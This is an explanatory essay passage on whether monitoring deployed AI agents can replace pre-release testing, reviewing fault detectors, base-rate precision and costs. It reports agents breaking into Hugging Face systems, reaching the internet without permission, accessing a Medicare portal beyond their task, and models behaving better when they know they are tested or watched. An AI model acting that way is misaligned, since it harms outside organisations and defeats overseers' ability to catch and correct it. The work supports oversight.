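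The shop should also keep counting cases of the issue in live use. If the payment provider started returning "held" next month, the regression test would still pass, but a daily comparison of the agent's promises with the provider's payments could reveal the new fault.

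## How accurate are automatic detectors on agent traces?

A detector that judges single traces has to be more accurate than one that tracks a rate, because each of its mistakes is a missed fault or a false alarm. Researchers have mostly tested such detectors on collections where at least a third of the traces are faulty, and in several studies they created the faults themselves. The best scores exceed 95%, but faults are much rarer in live use, so most of the alarms these detectors raise there could be false.

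Recall is the share of faulty traces that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of traces without faults that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are faulty, and it depends on how common faults are as well as on the detector.

### Traces labelled by rule

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected traces from two systems of cooperating agents. One analysed the stock market with 3 agents and 9 tools, and the other researched and wrote documents with 9 agents and 6 tools. The researchers ran each system with several language models and with instructions of varying quality. They obtained 894 traces from the writing system and 4,725 from the stock-market system. (They give the second total as 4,275, but their counts of normal and anomalous traces add up to the larger number, which also fits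 their scores.)

A script labelled a trace anomalous if an agent or tool ran more than once, if the run left the path an expert had set for that request, or if a step reported an error. It labelled 62% of the stock-market traces and 64% of the writing traces anomalous. The detectors used 16 features of each trace, such as the number of steps, the tools used, the response times and the amount of text processed.

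XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, learned from examples of both normal and anomalous traces. Support vector data description (SVDD) learned only from normal traces, drawing a boundary around them, and flagged any trace that fell outside. K-means grouped similar traces without using labels, and the researchers treated small or sparse groups as anomalous. The false-alarm counts below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

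| Method | Stock market: accuracy | Recall | False alarms | Writing: accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98.0% | 97.0% | 1 of 271 | 94.8% | 98.8% | 6 of 49 |
| SVDD | 96.5% | 96.3% | 9 of 271 | 89.6% | 97.7% | 12 of 49 |
| K-means | 85.3% | 95.4% | 84 of 271 | 83.0% | 81.4% | 7 of 49 |

A detector that called every trace anomalous would be right 62% or 64% of the time. The labels also partly explain the high scores. The script counted any repeated call as a fault, and the most important features for XGBoost and SVDD included the numbers of steps, tools and agents. The detectors could therefore succeed largely by learning the script's rule.

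That rule doesn't match what a company would call a fault. It would label a refund agent anomalous for sensibly checking an order's status twice. The gift-card run, in which the agent said that a queued refund had been paid, would count as normal because every call was correct, none was repeated and no step reported an error. XGBoost's 13 misses in the stock-market test were mostly short runs that left the expected path, also without repeating a call or causing an error. SVDD missed all 13 as well.

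### Faults inserted into correct traces

Another way to get labelled faults is to damage a correct trace. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 34,436 successful traces from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. At a chosen step in each trace, they introduced a wrong thought or action, added useless steps, or made the task impossible or already complete and had the agent carry on. A language model then wrote the rest of the run to fit the change. Because the researchers knew which step they had changed, they could label the location of the fault as well as the trace.

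The procedure succeeded for 31,742 traces, and the researchers paired each faulty version with its original. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the labeled fault type in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled location in 94.5%. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to report whether a trace was faulty and where the fault began.

| Model | Detection, macro-F1 | Correct step and description |
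|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no special training | 64.2% | 9.1% |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faulty and sound traces. To get credit for location, a model had to name the exact step and at least roughly quote or describe its content. The researchers added the second condition because models could otherwise score about 71.5% by guessing the step number.

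The training clearly helped a small model, but the comparison included only small models, so it doesn't show that a leading model would need the training. Liu and colleagues also left the simulated physical tasks out of the training and tested on them. The detection score on those tasks fell only from 83.8% to 83.1%, but the score for locating faults fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The same procedure produced the faults in these tasks and in the training data, so a detector might partly learn to recognise where the second model took over the writing, which wouldn't help with a real fault.

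In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into correct traces. In one altered trace, an agent handling a customer's roaming charges and phone upgrade also searched for new applications to download. Advani's detector is a small neural network trained only on correct traces, 5,752 in total. It learned to match a trace to its task and to reconstruct the sequence of steps, so it gives a high anomaly score to a trace that fits its task badly or is hard to reconstruct.

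The detector had an F1 of 0.92 on the altered traces. Simpler methods that averaged all the steps into one list of numbers reached at most 0.69, because one odd step has little effect on an average. Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better as a judge, at 0.95, but took about 600 milliseconds per trace, compared with 32 for the detector. The detector's F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten.

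Advani also reports recall on two outside collections: 86% on 3,802 traces from security tests and 92% on 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained sound traces, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

### Warning during a run

A detector that works step by step can raise an alarm while there is still time to stop the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that needs less than a millisecond per step and learns only from healthy runs. It describes each step in numbers, including a summary of the text, the tool used and any error, and predicts the next step's numbers from the earlier ones. A large prediction error means a surprising step. Since a slow fault may make each step only slightly surprising, the monitor keeps a running total:

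S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise of step t compared with healthy runs, and κ is a fixed allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, ever reach. If κ is 0.5, the threshold is 4, and every step after a fault has a surprise of 1, the total grows by 0.5 per step and passes the threshold on the ninth step after the fault.

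Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets and injected faults into many of them. Results depended heavily on the type of fault. The monitor detected 48–100% of loops, depending on the dataset, but only 5–50% of cases in which a tool returned damaged data and at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

The running total also needs time to build up. In AFTraj-2K, a collection from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor scored a failed run higher than a healthy one about 75% of the time. But with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms at that rate would.

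Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a judge, had different weaknesses from the monitor. It caught 55% of faults with 5% false alarms. It found all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted information, which the monitor always caught on the same data.

Ordinary code did better than the monitor on tasks whose right answer could be computed. For tasks in which the agent had to report a total, Dubey wrote one check that recalculated the total from the tool results and another that confirmed the agent had made every required call. Together, the checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after studying failures from the same set of runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. In that set, the checks caught 93% of failures with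 no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

An alarm during a run also makes a repair possible. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Trying again rescued 16% of them, and telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45%. Across all 120 runs, the share of successful tasks rose from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so none were spoiled. A detector with false alarms would also send back some correct runs.

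In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used failures that had occurred without deliberate interference. They trained a small neural network on the steps and final grades of about 62,000 completed runs from four benchmarks. After every step, the network estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. They set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would set off the alarm.

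On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a team has to choose between catching more failures and catching them earlier. When the network predicted failure three steps ahead, it gave a warning before the last step in 99.7% of failed runs, with about 17% of the run remaining on average, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of successful runs. When it predicted failure at any later point, it caught 88% of failed runs with about 55% of the run remaining, and the false alarm rate was 10.8%. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, predicting three steps ahead caught only 51% of failed runs, with 3.5% of the run remaining.

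Older methods for monitoring business processes and computer logs often caught as many failures, but they caught them late, with only 3–12% of the run left on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Huang and colleagues tried as a judge without training, ranked risky moments far less accurately than their network on all four benchmarks.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on new tasks or agents. Every task in the test set also appeared in training, and one benchmark had over 34,000 runs of 89 tasks, so the network may have partly learned which tasks agents usually fail. It also learned from the benchmarks' grades, which can mark a run as successful even when the agent broke a rule. When the researchers checked 265 successful shop runs from τ²-bench against five written rules, 21 broke at least one.

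### Finding the faulty step or agent

A team that knows a run has failed still has to find out where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. Before they discussed the labels, each expert was unsure about 15–30% of them.

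The researchers had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways: by reading the whole record at once, by going through it step by step until it found an error, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the record contained the error. The table shows its accuracy without the correct answer to the task, which it usually wouldn't have in live use. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and people designed the remaining one.

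| Method | Agent: assembled | Agent: designed | Step: assembled | Step: designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole record at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole record at once was the best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure. In the assembled systems, all three methods found the step where the error occurred less often than guessing would. Accuracy approached zero on records of 93 to 130 steps. An approximate answer can still save an engineer time, and in the designed system the whole-record method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which agent in that system made decisive errors most often, so they were more useful for finding a system's weakest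 part than for explaining a single failure.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every error in a trace instead of one decisive error. Experts found 841 errors in 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software. On naming both the type and the location of an error, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. Length was part of the difficulty, as the software traces averaged over 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and three of the eight models could not accept the whole input.

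Both sets of scores come from models current in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Sorting failures into categories may be easier than locating them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between human labels and the best of four automated judges.

The same text advises checking the test and its environment before blaming an agent, since a broken dependency or a wrong permission can make a correct action look faulty. It also accepts "unresolved" as the right verdict when the evidence fits several causes. In the gift-card case, the fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition would be the agent's false sentence, but the shop might prefer to make the tool return "awaiting approval" instead of "queued".

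### Why a score may not carry over

Natural failures can look quite different from injected ones, and the strong results on injected loops did not carry over to the natural failures Dubey found. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitor detected none of the seven, while a five-line program that checked for a final answer detected them all. The monitor also detected only one of three invented figures, and it tended to rate failed runs as less suspicious than healthy ones. The sample is very small, and Dubey had made the agent's output more random than usual, which also affected the monitor.

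Normal behaviour also changes with the model. Dubey set the monitor up on runs by one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. When Dubey set it up again on healthy runs by Llama, it scored a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

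Setting up the monitor again takes under two seconds of computing time, but someone has to supply runs from the new version that are known to be healthy. This is hardest just after a release, when new faults are most likely. If the shop had used last week's traces without noticing the gift-card fault, the monitor would have treated the false sentence as normal. A new harness or a renamed tool could cause similar problems.

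An unusual trace can also be a good one. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, found an unusual way around an airline's booking rules. A detector trained on past runs can flag such a route as new but can't determine whether the company would want it. Liu and colleagues count needless steps as a fault even when the agent completes the task, which makes sense for a loop but could penalise an agent that checks its work. If a better model solves problems in new ways, its best runs may get the highest anomaly scores.

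Other faults leave nothing unusual in the trace. On ATBench, an outside collection of safe and unsafe runs, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of cases in which an agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of cases in which it gave inaccurate information. The gift-card fault belongs with the inaccurate-information cases.

### What happens when faults are rare

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Advani's scores on altered traces imply almost exactly these figures. If a share p of all traces is faulty, the precision is:

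0.90 × p / (0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

For 100,000 traces, this gives:

| Share faulty | Faulty traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | under 2% |

The detector is the same in every row. On a balanced test set, nearly all its alarms are correct. When one trace in 100 is faulty, more than five in six of its alarms are false, because fault-free traces outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1 and the detector wrongly flags some of them.

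The same calculation can be applied to the published results, assuming that recall and false-alarm rates would stay the same in live use:

| Detector and data | Share faulty in the test | Recall | False alarms | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, XGBoost, stock market | 62% | 97% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 73% |
| Pathak and colleagues, XGBoost, writing | 64% | 99% | 12% | 93% | 8% |
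| Advani, altered traces | 46% | 91% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| Huang and colleagues, τ²-bench, three steps ahead | 34% | 99.7% | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Dubey, step monitor | 48% | 54% | 17% | 74% | 3% |

The 73% in the first row is based on a single false alarm among 271 normal traces. Five false alarms would have lowered it to 35%. Even Dubey's code checks, which raised no false alarms in 64 new healthy runs, could have a false-alarm rate as high as almost 5% by the 3/n rule. There are good reasons to expect a lower rate from a check that only redoes the arithmetic, but 64 runs are too few to prove it.

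If 1% of traces are faulty, a detector with 90% recall needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. If 0.1% are faulty, it needs a rate of 0.09%, and a team would have to run it on more than 3,300 sound traces without a false alarm to support a claim that it meets that rate. The rate must also be measured per run, because false alarms on individual steps add up. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps will interrupt 31% of sound runs that have 37 steps, the average length in one of Huang and colleagues' benchmarks.

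Whether low precision matters depends on what happens when the detector flags a session. If 1% of the shop's 5,000 daily sessions are faulty, the example detector will flag 45 faulty sessions and about 248 sound ones. Pausing all of them would needlessly hold up about 248 customers a day. But the detector is good enough to help an engineer decide which traces to read. The engineer can expect to find about three faults in 20 flagged traces, compared with one in 100 traces chosen at random.

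A second check can remove many false alarms. If a judge with the recall and false-alarm rate that Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the 5,850 traces flagged at the 1% rate, it would keep about 493 faulty and 257 sound ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 66%, but the two checks together would catch only 49% of the faults. These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, but an odd but correct solution might well mislead both.

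### Tests at the true failure rate

None of these studies tests a detector on a random sample of live traffic at its natural failure rate. Huang and colleagues come closest in one respect, because nobody injected their failures, but between 34% and 78% of their benchmark runs failed. Of Dubey's runs without injected faults, 37% failed. Who&When contains only failed runs, and experts found errors in 144 of the 148 TRAIL traces.

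The time needed to label traces probably explains much of this. If 0.1% of traces are faulty, a random sample of 5,000 contains about five faults. TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, so labeling the sample at that pace would take at least 2,500 hours. Refund conversations are far shorter, but labeling 5,000 of them at two minutes each would still take 167 hours. Five faults are also too few to measure recall with any confidence.

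A team can measure precision on its own traffic much more easily than recall, by reading a random sample of flagged traces. If 15 of 100 sampled traces are faulty, the true precision is probably between 9% and 23%. To estimate recall, the team also has to look for faults among the traces the detector passed, and in the 1% example only about one in 1,000 of those is faulty. The shop could instead take faults it learned of in other ways, such as from complaints or the payment provider's records, and count how many the detector had flagged. These faults would not be a random sample, since a fault that leads to a complaint may also be easier to detect.

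## When is monitoring no substitute for a test before release?

Even a detector that made no mistakes could report most faults only after the agent had acted. A team can accept this delay if the fault does little damage before somebody notices, the team can undo that damage, and the fault is common enough to show up. Monitoring alone is a poor choice when a single failure could do too much damage, when a fault affects very few people, or when the agent has hardly any users. Monitoring also costs money, takes up reviewers' time and intrudes on customers' privacy, which limits how much a team can do.

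### Harm before the alert

The damage from a recurring fault grows with the time it takes to find and stop it. Suppose a new version of the refund agent skips the identity check in ten refunds a day. A team that reviews refunds once a week will find the fault after three or four days on average, by which time the agent will have sent about 35 unchecked refunds. A daily review would reduce that to about five. But no review schedule can prevent the first unchecked refund, and if it went to an impostor, the money probably can't be recovered.

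Even fast detection may be too late for some harms. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. That is quick compared with the cases in Wu's study, but Meta could not make the data secret again.

OpenAI took much longer to discover two incidents in 2026. In one, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. In the other, an agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

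| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the act | July 11–13 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) |
| OpenAI learned of it | July 20 | August, by the 12th at the latest |
| Delay from the start of the act | 9 days | 44 to 55 days |
| OpenAI told the organisation | July 20 | September 10 |
| How OpenAI found it | An alert about other activity on its own network | A review of old runs |

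The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which also lists earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, but it resumed the hacking tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet on July 8.

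Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. The June alert was correct and came two weeks before the break-in, so the delay was mostly in deciding what to do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a similar problem. It quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

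In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a record of the run but did not learn what the agent had done until it searched its old runs after the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the access "might not have been discovered" without the attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show further delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before staff at the agency responsible saw the message. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

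The harm in that case seems to have been small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the same delay could have followed a far more serious act, because the agent's access had not alerted either organisation.

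### Can monitoring be fast enough?

Defenders of monitoring can reply that these delays were avoidable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company's anomaly detection, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. But by the time Hugging Face responded to the intrusion, the agents had been moving through several internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

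OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own claim, made after it studied what the agents had done. The alert would have been early enough if someone had responded by stopping the run, which nobody did in June. OpenAI therefore now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

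A guardrail can prevent the harm altogether. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tested. However, a team needs to test how often such a check fails before relying on it. If the shop blocks unverified refunds, for example, it first needs to try to get one past the block.

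A team can also delay the action instead of speeding up the alert. If the shop held every refund over $50 for 24 hours and checked the held refunds each morning, it could cancel a bad one before the money left. Honest customers would wait a day longer. The method also works only for actions that can wait, and the shop can't recall an email or a leaked password a day later.

### Harm during a test

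A test meant to protect users before release can itself harm outsiders, as both OpenAI incidents show. The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, and the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI says the Medicare access also happened while it was evaluating a model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

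OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the hacking test to measure the models' full ability. A filter that blocked every dangerous request would have spoiled the measurement. But a test of dangerous abilities can still include a monitor that alerts a person when the model goes outside the test, because such a monitor doesn't interfere with the model.

The incidents also suggest that public release is too late a deadline for some tests. An agent can do damage as soon as it can reach something outside its test environment. OpenAI now plans to test how models behave throughout development, including models it uses only internally. After the attack, it wrote an evaluation of how often a model attacks systems that are not part of its task. In early results, models given the instructions and harness of OpenAI's coding product did this less than 1% as often as models in the research setup.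 If OpenAI had run a test like this in a closed environment first, it might have learned how much the models' restraint depended on those instructions and that harness.

### Rare but severe faults

A fault that affects only a few users hardly changes any signal. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is an impostor who claims to be recovering from surgery and unable to find any identity documents, and the refund agent believes this story half the time. The fault then occurs once in 200,000 conversations, or once every 40 days at 5,000 conversations a day. The impostor leaves satisfied, so the share of frustrated customers doesn't rise, and no tool reports an error.

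Testing is much more efficient than monitoring for such a rare case because a tester can play the impostor instead of waiting for one to appear. Five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one wrongful refund. But someone has to think of the impostor's story, or think to ask an auditing agent to invent stories like it. Testers can get the idea from monitoring after the first fraud. In Wu's audit, checks added after the faults occurred would have blocked most repeats, but every one of those faults had already reached the user once.

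A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault, but not how much harm each case does. If 1% of customers get the new version, the shop will wait over ten years on average for the first such fraud in that group. The stage will almost certainly end without one, whether the new version is better or worse at resisting impostors.

Developers also have to make some decisions about dangerous abilities before release. For instance, to decide who should have access to a model and what safeguards it needs, a developer has to know whether it can find and exploit security flaws. Live traces can't establish this, because they show what users have asked for so far, not what the model could do for a skilled attacker. OpenAI gives this as the reason for running the kind of test that went wrong in July.

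Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may never see how people use it. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it overnight, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely almost entirely on what it learns before release.

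Tests before release can also falsely reassure developers, for instance when a model recognises a test and behaves better. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that a model might also change its behaviour when it knows somebody is monitoring it, so monitoring doesn't avoid this problem. A developer therefore needs both tests and monitoring, but only the tests can inform the decision to release.

### Little traffic

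With very few users, a team can't learn much by comparing groups. Suppose a product has ten users and five of them get a new version. Four of those five have trouble, compared with one of the five who kept the old version. If the versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The gap has to be at least four users to meet the usual 5% standard, so a new version could double the number of users who have trouble without giving the team statistical evidence of it.

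Counting conversations instead of users doesn't solve this. Ten users with 20 conversations each produce 200 conversations, but one user's conversations tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks only about gift cards can run into the same fault 20 times.

Hylak points out that the stakes can be high even when an agent has few users. For example, five employees might use an agent to approve payments to the shop's suppliers, and a single error could cost the shop more than a hundred wrong refunds.

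A team with ten users who each have two conversations a day gets 20 traces a day, which one person can read in 40 minutes at two minutes each. That takes less work than building a detector. The team can also run a suite of 50 tasks with ten trials each, which quickly produces 500 runs, as many conversations as the users would have in 25 days. It can run the old and new versions on the same tasks, so that differences between users don't obscure the result. Reading traces is still useful because the suite can't show what those ten people will ask for next month.

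### Costs, reviewers and privacy

Rao and colleagues compiled a list of obstacles to monitoring from a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants. The list shows what practitioners and researchers find difficult, but doesn't measure how common or serious each difficulty is.

Several participants named cost as an obstacle, and some said long agent tasks were particularly expensive to monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank using agents to sign up clients would find it impractically expensive to store and process a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They also report that the classifiers Anthropic uses to catch policy violations once added 23% to the computation needed to run a model, and that Anthropic reduced this to about 1%. It did so by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that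 the light check flags.

The saving is easy to reproduce with made-up figures. If a full check adds 23%, a light check adds 0.5%, and the light check passes 2% of traffic on to the full one, the total is:

0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%

But the full check never runs on the other 98% of traces. A fault reaches the full check only if the light check detects some sign of it, which is more likely for faults its designers had in mind. A team that saves money this way loses some of its ability to find unknown failures, which is the main reason for monitoring. Reading a few random traces from the 98% would recover some of that ability.

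Storing only a sample of traces has a similar drawback. Srikumar and Nguyen note that computer network monitors may record one packet of data in 1,000. Such sampling works well for estimating how common something is, but if OpenAI had kept only one run in 1,000, it would almost certainly have had no record of the Medicare access. Searching complete records is expensive, however. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors. The review had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of incidents.

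The cost of monitoring grows with traffic, while the cost of a test suite grows with the number of versions. If the shop releases a new version each week and runs 100 tasks five times on it, it pays for 500 test runs a week, compared with 35,000 live conversations to store and check. When both methods can catch a fault, the test will usually be cheaper.

People also have to review what the software flags. The example detector raised about 293 alerts a day at the shop, most of them false. Reviewing them would take more than 24 hours of work a day if each took five minutes, enough to keep three people busy full time. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Srikumar and Nguyen add that a reviewer needs to know the field, since telling a defensible decision about a bank client from a discriminatory one takes more than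 a quick glance.

Even a qualified reviewer may lack the facts needed to judge a live run. In live use, the right answer is often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. The shop may not learn that it paid an impostor until the real customer complains weeks later. In a test, the shop knows which customers are impostors because it invented them. The logs may also be spread across companies, so neither the shop nor its model provider can see the whole run.

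Privacy also limits monitoring. Removing names from traces may not make them anonymous, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite, because the times and details of an agent's actions can still identify someone. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, which makes it harder for outsiders to check its monitoring. Tests with invented customers avoid most of these problems.

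Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding in advance what to log, who can see it and how long to keep it. They mainly propose monitoring according to risk, with close attention to an agent that checks loan applications and much less to one that summarises meetings. That is sensible as long as the team judges risk by what the agent can reach, not by how harmless its task sounds. The Medicare agent, for example, was only supposed to research medical spending.

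Another obstacle arose when Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack: the commercial models it tried first refused to process them because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. It advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

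### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires both testing and monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and neither can replace the other. Under Article 9, the system's provider must test it before putting it on the market, against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation, so the provider has to design its monitoring before release. The provider must also use what it learns from monitoring to update its risk assessment.

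These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

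Under Article 73 of the Act, a provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less time in the most serious cases. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare access, though the access probably would not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Australia is considering a reporting duty for AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one.

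### Choosing a method

A team can sort the agent's tools by what they could do, even though it can't sort unknown failures by severity. `lookup_order` changes nothing in the shop's records, while `issue_refund` and `send_email` have effects that the shop may not be able to reverse. The team can then limit tools like `issue_refund` and `send_email` and test them more heavily, without knowing what fault will occur. The table applies this to the refund agent. "Frequent" means often enough to appear in a few days of traffic.

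| Kind of failure | Example | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Known, reversible, frequent | The agent says that a queued refund has been paid | Regression test on each version; daily count in live use |
| Known, reversible, rare | The agent misstates the return period for orders placed on February 29 | Regression test that creates the case |
| Known, irreversible, frequent | The agent issues refunds without an identity check | Test before release; a guardrail that blocks the refund |
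| Known, irreversible, rare | An impostor talks the agent out of the check | Adversarial tests before release; a guardrail; a delay on large refunds |
| Unknown, reversible, frequent | A supplier's change makes the agent's answers wrong | Live signals, then reading the affected traces |
| Unknown, reversible, rare | The agent invents a loyalty scheme for one customer | Random trace reading; complaints |
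| Unknown, irreversible, frequent | A new version starts emailing customers' addresses to the wrong courier | Replay of old conversations before release; then a small staged release with a monitor that can pause the agent |
| Unknown, irreversible, rare | The agent gets into another company's system | Strict limits on what the agent can reach; open-ended audits in a closed environment; a monitor that can pause the run; complete traces |
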